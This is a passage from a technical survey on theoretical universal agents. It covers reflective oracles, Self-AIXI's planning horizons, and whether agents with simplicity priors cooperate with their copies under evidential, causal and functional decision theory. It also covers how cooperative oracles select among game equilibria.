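A reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle, removes the circularity in Self-AIXI's class of policies. Before defining any agent, we fix the class as all policies that programs with the oracle can follow. Such a program can estimate suitable mixtures $\zeta$ and $\xi$ and use them to estimate the value of each action, with the oracle breaking ties. A program with the oracle can therefore follow Self-AIXI's policy, so the class already contains it. Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to give Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy, a problem that Catt and colleagues had left open.

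Meulemans and colleagues use the method that produced a dominating policy for games to build a mixture $\rho$ over all universes that programs with the oracle can generate. An agent that plans against $\rho$ is itself a program with the oracle. If the environment is one too, a third program can run the two in alternation, passing the agent's actions to the environment and the environment's percepts to the agent. The output of this third program is one of the universes in $\rho$. The same program can run several agents at once, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about itself and about the others.

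### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, although the agent needs only the predictions of its own mixture. Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose another kind of oracle, which answers questions about the mixture directly. Let $\tau$ give the oracle's probability of answering yes to each query. Let $\lambda^\tau_M$ be the universe that program $M$ generates with this oracle, and let $w_M$ be the program's prior weight. The mixture is

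$$\rho_\tau=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda^{\tau}_M .$$

A query consists of a history $h$ written in bits, a possible next bit $b$ and a threshold $p$. The oracle must answer yes if $\rho_\tau(b\mid h)>p$ and no if $\rho_\tau(b\mid h)<p$, and may answer at random if $\rho_\tau(b\mid h)=p$. When $\tau$ meets these conditions, $\rho_\tau$ is a reflective universal inductor.

The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers affect what the programs print, which determines $\rho_\tau$, which determines the correct answers. Suppose that, after some history, a program with weight 0.4 asks the oracle whether the next bit is 1 with probability above 1/2, and then prints the opposite of the answer. The other programs contribute 0.35 to the probability of a 1 and 0.25 to that of a 0. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability of a 1 would be 0.35, and if it always answered no, it would be 0.75,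 so both answers would be wrong. If it answers yes with probability 0.625, this program prints 1 with probability 0.375, and the total probability of a 1 is $0.35+0.4\times0.375=0.5$. This equals the threshold, so the definition allows the oracle to answer at random.

A full oracle must be consistent for all histories and thresholds at once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists for every prior that gives each program positive weight and that a program can approximate from below. It is unclear whether each prior has only one. Their proof requires each program to compute a limit on its number of queries before it sends the first one, and to do this again for every bit it prints.

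Without a limit, a program could repeat one query until it got a yes. It would eventually continue if a yes had any positive probability, but would run forever if the probability were zero, so a tiny change in the oracle could cause a large change in $\rho_\tau$. A reflective oracle can handle such programs because it may treat stalled programs arbitrarily, but the inductor has to leave out their missing probability.

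| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The next bit under one mixture |
| Probability that a program stalls | Divided arbitrarily among the possible outputs | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Queries per output | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
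| Planning | Can be exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon that can grow |

Leaving out the missing probability is closer to Solomonoff's original idea. The choice matters little for an agent whose true universe never stalls, since Meulemans and colleagues note that the guarantees of convergence and limited prediction loss hold with either oracle. The inductor is perhaps most attractive because it resembles a learned prediction model, which gives an answer without simulating the agents it predicts.

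### How far ahead does an agent need to plan?

With either oracle, a self-predicting agent can belong to its own class. It remains open whether planning one step ahead is enough. Meulemans and colleagues study $k$-step planners, which choose the best plan for the next $k$ actions and assume that they will follow their self-model afterwards. A natural argument is that any $k$ should be enough, because once the self-model has learned to predict a $k$-step planner, adding $k$ steps of search gives the effect of $2k$ steps, and so on.

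Meulemans and colleagues show that this argument can fail for every fixed $k$. Their counterexample has two actions, up and down. For $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, suppose going up gives a reward of 0.85 at every step until the agent first goes down, and 0 after that. Going down gives 1 if the previous action was also down, and 0 otherwise. Going down forever gives 0 once and then 1 at every step, for a value of 0.9, so an agent that has always gone up should switch.

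But suppose the self-model assigns probability close to 1 to the agent going up at the next step, even if it has just gone down. Going down would then earn nothing for two steps, and even maximum reward at every step after that would be worth only $0.9^2=0.81$. The one-step planner therefore goes up every time, which confirms its self-model. The agent predicts itself and its environment correctly, and its beliefs contain a grain of truth, yet it earns 0.85 per step when it could soon be earning 1. For $k=10$ the same construction works if going up earns between 0.314 and 0.349, so the agent loses about two thirds of the available reward.

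To make the agent hold these beliefs from the start, the proof uses a specially designed universal machine on which this environment and the policy of always going up have very short programs. The result covers Self-AIXI as well as embedded agents, with any oracle or none. It disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues, since the hypotheses include all programs and are not an exotic class. It doesn't show that the condition fails for every universal machine, and the condition may hold for a more natural one.

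Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the planning horizon grow without limit as time passes. The self-model's predictions after $k$ steps can change a plan's value by at most $\gamma^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. If the self-model in the up-and-down example always predicts that the agent will go up once its search ends, then going down for $k$ steps is worth $0.9-0.9^k$, which exceeds 0.85 once $k$ reaches 29.

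Agents with growing horizons therefore approach a best response to their own beliefs, without the off-policy condition. The same approach works with the reflective universal inductor. Computing exact values might take infinitely many queries, but an agent can approximate them with a limited number and improve the approximation over time. However, growing horizons give up much of what made Self-AIXI attractive, because the number of plans to consider grows quickly. With two actions, there are more than 500 million plans of 29 steps, even before counting percepts. Longer planning also does not correct any dogmatic beliefs the agents have about the environment.

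### Wyeth's proposal

Wyeth keeps the one-step rule because an agent that plans further ahead assumes it will control its later actions, and the cleaning robot may not. Wyeth's agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its actions and percepts with a single mixture over programs that use a reflective oracle. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward under this mixture, and assumes nothing about its later choices beyond what the mixture predicts. If it has often misbehaved in radioactive rooms, it expects to do so again and can decide not to enter one.

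This works in the limit if a program with the oracle can describe the environment, the agent and the way radiation alters the agent's actions, and if every action always has at least some minimum probability. The agent's estimates of its actions' values then converge to the true values, which account for later corruption. The minimum probability keeps the agent exploring, so it also learns about actions it would not choose.

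Whether an agent has one mixture or two also matters less with a reflective oracle. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures each dominate the other. The oracle turns every program into complete conditional probabilities, so a third program can combine one program's action predictions with another's percept predictions. Self-AIXI can therefore come to predict as if it were part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is separate. Joint AIXI's mixture, by contrast, does not dominate AIXI's. But dominance only limits the total difference in prediction loss. Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI may still disagree early on, or about actions they never take, and those predictions can determine what they do.

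Self-reflective AIXI also faces the swimmer's problem. Planning further ahead would get it into the water, but it would then have to assume that it controls its later actions. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves the problem. In the proposed theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it faces that environment and will keep following its one-step rule. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. A special choice of oracle might repair the proof, but Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

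## Does a universal agent cooperate with its copy?

The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues has beliefs about whole universes, and it updates them on its own actions as well as its percepts. This matters most when the universe contains another agent like it, because its own choice is then evidence about what the other will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence can make cooperation look better than defection. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should act on such evidence. Whether a universal agent would do so depends on its prior.

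### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. It has proof that the other agent runs the same program, it cares only about its own reward, and the two can't communicate. As before, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, whatever the other agent does.

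An agent that uses causal decision theory compares what its two actions would cause. It and its copy choose simultaneously, so neither choice affects the other, and the agent defects to gain the extra 1. It defects even if it is certain that the copy will make the same choice.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action it would most like to learn it had taken. If the agent learned that it had cooperated, it would know that its copy had too, and that it had earned 2. If it learned that it had defected, it would know that it had earned 1. It therefore cooperates.

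The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, but is also evidence that the closed box is empty. Lewis favoured the causal answer in both cases.

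An evidential agent can cooperate even if the other agent isn't a perfect copy. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, minus the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, and the other agent's cooperation raises it by 2, so an evidential agent cooperates if $\Delta$ is above 1/2. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability 0.8, whichever choice that is, $\Delta$ is 0.6. Cooperating then earns 1.6 on average and defecting earns 1.4. If the probability is 0.7, $\Delta$ is 0.4, and cooperating earns 1.4 while defecting earns 1.6.

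In 2015, Tom Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory to sequences of choices. A causal agent updates its beliefs on the percepts it imagines while planning, but not on the actions. An evidential agent can update on each action when its plan reaches that action, or on its whole policy at once. If it updates on the whole policy, a plan to cooperate tomorrow counts as evidence about what a copy will do today. Meulemans and colleagues use the first evidential version, which updates on one action at a time.

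### When are beliefs coupled?

In a repeated game where the agents know the rules, each universe that the embedded agent considers specifies a policy for every agent. Within each universe, the agents choose independently given the history. The agent's action carries information about the others only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. Two agents may have similar policies because they share an origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they have found the same solution to similar problems.

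Meulemans and colleagues measure this with the prior $w$. They assume that each universe $\lambda$ gives every action and percept a positive probability, so that it determines exactly one policy $\pi$ for the agent and one environment $\nu$. The degree of similarity is

$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes in which the agent has policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of those with environment $\nu$. If the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, $S$ is zero for every universe and the beliefs are decoupled. Otherwise they are coupled. The average of $S$ under the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, the number of bits that each reveals about the other.

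For example, suppose an agent thinks its own policy is equally likely to be "cooperate 90 per cent of the time" or "defect 90 per cent of the time". It assigns probability 0.1 to the other agent being a copy. If the other agent is not a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same two. The universe in which both mostly cooperate then has weight $0.1\times\tfrac12+0.9\times\tfrac14=0.275$. If the policies were independent, the weight would be 0.25, so $S$ is about 0.14 bits. Each of the two universes in which the policies differ has weight 0.225, so $S$ is about −0.15 bits.

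With a large class of policies, the same 10 per cent can produce a much higher degree of similarity. If a policy has weight $2^{-100}$, the universe in which both agents follow it has a weight of about $0.1\times2^{-100}$, compared with $2^{-200}$ if their policies were independent, so $S$ is about 97 bits. The cap on total prediction loss falls from 200 bits to about 103 if both agents follow this policy, and rises by only 0.15 bits if their policies differ.

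A lower cap doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a prior can be strongly coupled and still make the same predictions as its decoupled counterpart. But if we average over universes using the coupled prior's weights, its expected loss is never higher than the decoupled prior's.

An embedded agent with decoupled beliefs provably behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In the prisoner's dilemma with known rules and no concern for the future, such an agent always defects.

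### How two copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which two copies have to discover that they are copies. The agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever with a discount factor of 0, so each cares only about the current round. This rules out the usual reasons for cooperating in a repeated game, which are to gain future rewards and avoid future punishments.

Each agent has a prior over a large class of deterministic policies. It assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other agent having the same policy as itself, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Both agents have the same prior and the same rule for breaking ties, so in fact they always take the same action.

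Suppose both have defected in every round so far. Let $m$ be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in all of these rounds against a defecting opponent. If the other agent is a copy, only one policy has to fit the history, which has probability $m$. If it isn't, two separately drawn policies have to fit, which has probability $m^2$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{copy}\mid\text{history})=\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m+(1-\alpha)m^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}.$$

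The agent's own next action is equally probable under both hypotheses, so considering an action doesn't change this probability. If the other agent is a copy, it will match the action. If not, the action carries no information about it. The difference $\Delta$ is therefore equal to the probability that the other agent is a copy, and the agent cooperates once that probability exceeds 1/2, which happens when

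$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

Suppose, for example, that $m$ is $0.05+0.95\times2^{-k}$ after $k$ rounds. The 0.05 is the prior weight of policies that never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remaining weight drops out in each round. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agents' beliefs change as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m$ | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
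|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | +0.01 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate in the fifth round. This pattern is less common than five defections, so each agent's probability that the other is a copy rises to 0.79. That probability can't fall while their actions keep matching, because $m$ never rises as the history gets longer, so they cooperate forever. The policy "defect four times, then always cooperate" belongs to the class, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, and no oracle is needed.

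With $\alpha=0.04$, the agents always defect. The probability they assign to facing a copy rises towards 0.45 but never reaches 1/2, because two independent policies that always defect explain the history nearly as well. The agents always defect if $\alpha$ is below $0.05/1.05$, or about 0.048. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, they cooperate from the first round.

An unconditional defector can't exploit the agent with $\alpha=0.1$ for long. The agent cooperates only once, in the fifth round, and loses 1 as a result. Two copies with deterministic policies always act the same after the same history, so the agent then assigns zero probability to facing a copy and defects from then on.

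### In what sense is this an equilibrium?

When the copies cooperate, both predict correctly and neither expects to gain by changing its policy. But mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of a single round, because a lone defector would earn 3. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two other kinds of equilibrium, in which an agent that considers deviating may expect the others to act differently too.

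In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own mixture over universes, and the agent treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. Each mixture must also give the correct probabilities for what happens. In the $\varepsilon$ version, a mixture's probability for any event may be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

Embedded agents converge to subjective embedded equilibria in infinitely repeated games where they know their rewards and see all actions. Each agent's mixture must contain a grain of truth about the actual universe and give every finite history a positive probability. Then, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents' policies and beliefs form an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If the beliefs are decoupled, this reduces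 to Kalai and Lehrer's result.

The exact version must also define the probability that the other agent defects given that this one does, because if both are certain to cooperate, that probability is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define it as a limit of beliefs that give every history some probability. For example, let both agents cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$, and let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero. For every positive $\epsilon$, a defecting agent would expect the other to defect too, so cooperating is the best response. But if the probability $\epsilon$ went instead to the outcome where only this agent defects, the agent would expect to earn 3 by defecting. The equilibrium therefore depends on what the agents believe would happen if one defected, an event with probability zero.

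In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents use the same distribution over universes to judge actions that their actual policies would never produce. This distribution reflects how their policies might depend on one another. For actions that can occur, they use the true probabilities. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if, under the shared distribution, when one agent defects, the other has at least an even chance of defecting too. If the distribution instead holds the other agents' policies fixed, the embedded equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria.

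Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium could produce. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, by contrast, play in any subjective equilibrium of a repeated game matches that of some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if all the agents use the same mixture, their play eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of play in some $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium. The two copies in the example satisfy this condition because they have the same prior, but agents with different priors may not.

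The theorem is compatible with both outcomes of the example, lasting cooperation with $\alpha=0.1$ and lasting defection with $\alpha=0.04$. It describes the agents' eventual behaviour, given their prior, and doesn't favour cooperation over defection.

A correlated equilibrium can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though its agents act on related signals. When an agent considers ignoring its signal, it assumes that the others will still obey theirs. An agent told to cooperate therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever signal the other received.

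The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria are closer to embedded equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a single probability distribution over combinations of actions in which every action with positive probability is at least as good as any other, given what each action implies about the other agents. Suppose that both agents cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the other two outcomes has probability 1/8. Each agent then expects the other to cooperate with probability 3/4 if it cooperates itself and 1/4 if it defects. Both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

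Agents that choose independently can't produce these probabilities, but an embedded equilibrium has to match what the agents' policies actually produce. Meulemans and colleagues show that adding signals can recover any dependency equilibrium. A device draws a pair of actions from Spohn's distribution and sends each agent its own action. An agent considering a different action uses the same distribution to predict what the other agent would do.

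### Does a simplicity prior make copies likely?

The example assumes a value for $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a high value, because a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to contain the agent's code only once, so it is roughly half as long as a program for two different agents of similar complexity.

Solomonoff's prior over universes is also provably coupled whichever universal machine we use to measure program length, and with any oracle or none, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. The degree of similarity between a policy and an environment can be arbitrarily large.

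The idea of the proof is to take a policy and an environment that share a long subroutine. If each takes about 1,000 bits to specify on its own, and a program for both takes only slightly more, their degree of similarity is close to 1,000 bits. The full proof is harder because many programs can generate the same universe, and each adds to its weight. A more general version covers any two program templates that use the same subroutines, provided another program can determine what each subroutine does from observations of the whole.

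The coupling may still have little effect on what an agent predicts. Wyeth showed that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture over actions and percepts dominates a pair of separate mixtures, and vice versa. So keeping the mixtures separate adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total prediction loss, however complex the copy is. Wyeth calls the difference between the joint and separate mixtures essentially just an inductive bias.

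But a small bias can determine what the agents do forever. The priors with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.04$ differ by a factor of 2.5 (about 1.3 bits) in the weight of the copy hypothesis, yet one leads to permanent cooperation and the other to permanent defection. The agents that always defect predict each other increasingly well, so their later experience gives them no reason to change.

The argument from simplicity is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that specifying "the other agent is the same" takes $c$ bits, so that $\alpha=2^{-c}$. This may save thousands of bits compared with specifying two complicated programs, but while both agents defect, the alternative hypothesis needs only two short programs that always defect. If such a program takes $d$ bits, its weight $2^{-d}$ is roughly the limit of $m$, and the agents eventually cooperate only if $c$ is less than about $d$. In the example,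 always defecting takes 4.3 bits, and a copy takes 3.3 bits with $\alpha=0.1$ or 4.6 bits with $\alpha=0.04$. Differences this small depend on the choice of universal machine.

Neither Meulemans and colleagues nor Wyeth proves that a universal agent with Solomonoff's prior cooperates with its copy. The worked example uses a prior built for the purpose. Wyeth expects learning from an agent's own actions to affect how it plays against copies, but had not studied the case as of July 2025.

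### Cooperating because of a false belief

An ordinary Bayesian agent can also cooperate with its copy if it doesn't know the rules of the game. Meulemans and colleagues change the example so that each agent's percept contains its own reward and the other agent's action. The agent is no longer certain that the other chooses independently. It gives probability $\alpha$ to a copying environment, which returns the agent's own action as the other agent's action, and divides the rest among environments that contain an ordinary opponent.

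After a history in which the two actions always matched, the copying environment has predicted everything with probability 1, and the ordinary opponents have done so with probability $m$. The posterior probability of the copying environment is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m},$$

exactly the same as the embedded agent's probability that it faces a copy. The threshold and the play are the same too. With $\alpha=0.1$, two such agents defect four times and then cooperate forever.

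The embedded agent treats its cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, whereas the ordinary agent believes that its cooperation causes its copy to cooperate. That belief is false, but the agent and its copy always act alike, so neither ever sees what happens when only one of them defects.

We can tell the two beliefs apart by adding a random fault that sometimes reverses an agent's action after it has decided. If the agent decides to cooperate and the fault makes it defect, the copying environment predicts that the other agent will defect too, but a copy with no fault would still cooperate.

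Meulemans and colleagues conclude that embedded and ordinary agents that don't know the game have mathematically the same set of subjective equilibria. They consider a high $\alpha$ harder to justify for the copying environment, which they call ad hoc, than for a universe with identical agents. But a program that returns its input is very short, so a universal prior also gives the copying environment a fair amount of weight. Cooperation between two universal agents would therefore not show that they were reasoning evidentially.

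### What if the agent already knows what it will do?

The evidential argument requires the agent to be uncertain about its own policy. If it gave probability 1 to one policy, the mutual information between its policy and its environment would be zero, and it would learn nothing from taking the action it expected to take. The argument then depends on how the agent would explain an action it was almost sure it wouldn't take.

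Suppose the agent is nearly certain that both copies will cooperate. It gives probability $\epsilon$ to both defecting, perhaps because it has misunderstood the program they share. It also gives probability $\delta$ to its own action going wrong while the copy's does not. If it defected, the probability that the copy had cooperated would be

$$\frac{\delta}{\epsilon+\delta}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at one in a thousand, this is about 0.999. The agent then expects to earn nearly 3 by defecting and about 2 by cooperating, so it defects. Cooperation is better only if a shared change of mind is more likely than an individual mistake, or roughly if $\epsilon$ is greater than $\delta$. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, however small they both are.

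The worked example avoids this problem because its copies are deterministic and never make mistakes. Real copies might run on different hardware or receive slightly different inputs. An agent that had studied its own code carefully might also think that a copy's unexpected action was more likely due to a fault in that copy alone.

Philosophers have made a similar point about evidential decision theory since the 1980s, known as the tickle defence. If an agent notices the inclination that leads to its choice, it already has the evidence that the choice would provide, so evidential and causal decision theory may recommend the same choice. The defence avoids some of evidential theory's odd recommendations, but it may also remove an agent's reason to cooperate with its copy.

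### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept every calculation so far and still recommend defecting. The calculations show that cooperating is good news, but receiving good news doesn't increase what the agent earns. In the earlier example with a light and two buttons, pressing left raised the agent's probability of a green light from 0.26 to 0.74, although neither button affected the light. If green is worth 1, an evidential agent would pay up to 0.48 to press left. A causal theorist would call that a mistake, and would say that cooperating with a copy is the same kind of mistake.

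Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent outside the system it is modelling. Such an agent's actions are interventions, so it makes sense to ask what they would change. But an embedded agent's decision is one of the events that the universe produces. They argue that treating this decision as an intervention makes the agent ignore evidence, which leads to worse predictions and so to worse decisions.

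The claim about worse predictions isn't convincing in this case. A causal agent could learn from its past actions and use causal reasoning only for its current choice. Once confident that it faced a copy, it would correctly predict in every round that both would defect, yet it would still earn less than the cooperating pair.

The most intuitive argument for cooperating is that two evidential agents can earn 2 per round, while two causal agents earn 1. The causal theorist answers that these agents face different opponents. An agent whose copy cooperates could earn 3 by defecting but takes 2, while an agent whose copy defects can earn at most 1. Whatever the other agent does, the causal agent takes the better of the two rewards available to it.

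This answer is harder to defend if the agent can choose its decision rule before anyone copies it. The choice then affects both agents, so causal reasoning favours a rule that cooperates with copies. Once the game begins, the same reasoning favours breaking that rule. Meulemans and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases where causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time and evidential decision theory does not.

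Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, also recommends cooperating. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in its copies. To apply the theory, we have to say what would be true if a deterministic program had returned a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of that. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the question by making the agent uncertain about which program it is. This gives similar recommendations in the twin game, but only while the agent remains uncertain.

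A designer who plans to run many copies of one agent doesn't have to settle the dispute. The choice of program causally determines how all the copies behave, so even by causal reasoning, a program that cooperates with its copies is better than one that defects against them. The designer still has to make the program recognise a copy, and decide what it should do when it meets an agent that is similar but not identical.

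## Which equilibrium do agents that predict each other end up in?

The convergence theorems show that the agents' play comes to resemble some equilibrium, or that their policies approach one. Many games have several equilibria, and some are much worse for everyone than others. Accurate prediction doesn't determine which one the agents reach, because they can predict each other perfectly in a bad equilibrium as well as in a good one.

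### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the agents are, but patient agents can also sustain cooperation. Suppose both play grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Each earns 2 per round, for a total discounted value of $2/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that defects now earns 3 and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

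$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;3+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2\ge 3-2\gamma\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\gamma\ge\tfrac12 .$$

Below that, grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. With $\gamma=0.4$, for example, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting 3.67.

Other equilibria favor one agent. Suppose agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 defects every third round, and both respond to any departure from this schedule by defecting forever. Agent 1 then averages 2.33 per round and agent 2 averages 1.33. Agent 2 has the most to gain from breaking the schedule in the round just before agent 1's next defection, but complying is still better for it if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.83.

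Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the agents are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any combination of average rewards that the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the minimum the others can force it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so agent 1's average could be anything from just above 1 to just below 2.5.

According to Leike, the theorem that Thompson sampling converges to approximate equilibrium does not imply that two universal agents using this method will cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Leike adds that the outcome will depend on the agents' priors and on the randomness of their policies.

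### A game without any conflict

The problem remains even when the agents want exactly the same thing. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $q$, agent 1 expects $2q$ from A and $1-q$ from B, so A is better when $q$ is above 1/3. A single round has three equilibria: both agents choose A and earn 2, both choose B and earn 1, or each chooses A with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

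The prior can determine whether learning agents settle on A or B. Suppose each agent cares only about the current round and forecasts the other's choice from past frequencies, starting as if it had already seen A in 3 of 10 rounds. Both agents give A a probability of 0.3, so both choose B. The probability then falls to 3/11 and keeps falling, so the agents choose B forever while their predictions keep improving. If both had started from 4 of 10 rounds, they would have chosen A forever. If one starts from 3 and the other from 5, they choose different actions in the first round and both choose A from then on.

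Chance can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Norman's example included agents that randomise until they happen to coordinate and then repeat the same actions. If two such agents toss fair coins between A and B, they are as likely to get stuck with B as to settle on A. With Thompson sampling, the outcome can depend on which hypotheses the agents happen to draw. Leike shows that the sampling agents' beliefs eventually settle down, so early draws can have permanent effects.

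The third influence is the reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. When agents know each other's programs and play a single round, the oracle alone determines which equilibrium they reach, since each of the three equilibria corresponds to some reflective oracle.

When agents learn, the oracle still breaks ties and assigns the probability that programs in their mixtures leave unassigned. If this moves the forecast for A across 1/3, it changes which action looks better. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the equilibrium with higher rewards.

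### Can we choose a better oracle?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so choosing a different oracle can't make agents that play best responses cooperate. Proposals for reaching cooperation therefore change the agents as well as the oracle.

A mirror agent uses the oracle to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, then cooperates with the same probability. If two mirror agents meet, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the oracle determines which one they use. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a variant called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its opponent's. Two NicerBots can't both exceed each other, so the only consistent outcome is that both cooperate with probability 1, whichever oracle they share. The drawback is that NicerBot sometimes cooperates with an opponent that always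 defects.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts (Garrabrant 2017, with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon), avoids this drawback by keeping the agents exact mirrors of each other and choosing the oracle. The chosen oracle is a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other consistent outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. With such an oracle, two mirror agents are certain to cooperate.

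More generally, each agent in *Cooperative Oracles* has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the agent must have a response that keeps the outcome in this set, and its possible responses must satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every agent's fair set. The procedure selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from these shared outcomes.

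Suppose each agent greedily wants to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 points and the other 1.8. For each point it falls short of 2.1, it insists that the other get at least 0.1 points less than 1.8. These demands conflict, but the agents can still cooperate most of the time. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 1.77 points, 0.23 less than under full cooperation.

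The procedure doesn't always give a unique answer. If agent 2 cooperates unconditionally and agent 1 objects only to earning less than agent 2, agent 1 may do anything. Every such outcome is Pareto optimal, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

Spectators cause a more serious difficulty. If the game includes a jailer who has no actions but wants both prisoners to do badly, every change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. *Cooperative Oracles* deals with this by considering, for each agent, only the agents on which its choices or rewards depend. The prisoners don't depend on the jailer, so the procedure first finds the best outcome for the two of them and then holds it fixed.

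This works for any finite number of agents, but it can fail for infinitely many. One example is an endless line of agents, each of which wants to output 1 with as high a probability as possible. Each agent must use half the probability of the agent before it, unless that probability is 0, in which case it can choose freely. Any positive probability doubles with each step back along the line, so all probabilities before some point must be 0. But the last agent with probability 0 could always switch to 1 without affecting the agents before it, so no outcome is optimal. To fix this, Garrabrant also accepts limits of optimal outcomes, including the one where every agent has probability 0.

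The test of dependence is also too crude, because it counts even tiny effects. Suppose the jailer has to give a bonus of $10^{-10}$ to one prisoner or the other. Everyone's reward then depends on everyone's actions, and if the rewards still add up to zero, the procedure again accepts any shared probability of cooperation. A reader raised this objection, and Garrabrant agreed with it but had no solution.

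The post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* explains that the existence proof for cooperative oracles carries over to reflective oracles. But the construction of an oracle that produces a given consistent outcome doesn't cover every game. It assumes that each agent's strategy changes continuously with the others' strategies, whereas a best response in matching pennies jumps between heads and tails when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2.

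The oracle's freedom at ties does not always fill in the jump. In the post's counterexample, agent 1 tosses a fair coin and agent 2 asks the oracle, up to twice, whether agent 1 shows heads more than half the time. Agent 2 makes move 1 if the oracle answers yes twice, move 2 if it answers yes and then no, and move 3 if it answers no the first time. Because the coin is fair, the oracle can answer yes with any probability $r$, which gives the moves probabilities $r^2$, $r(1-r)$ and $1-r$. With $r=1/2$ these are 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and with $r=1$ agent 2 always makes move 1. The average of these two strategies is 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent, and no value of $r$ produces it. The set of possible responses is therefore not convex, but the fixed-point theorem requires it to be.

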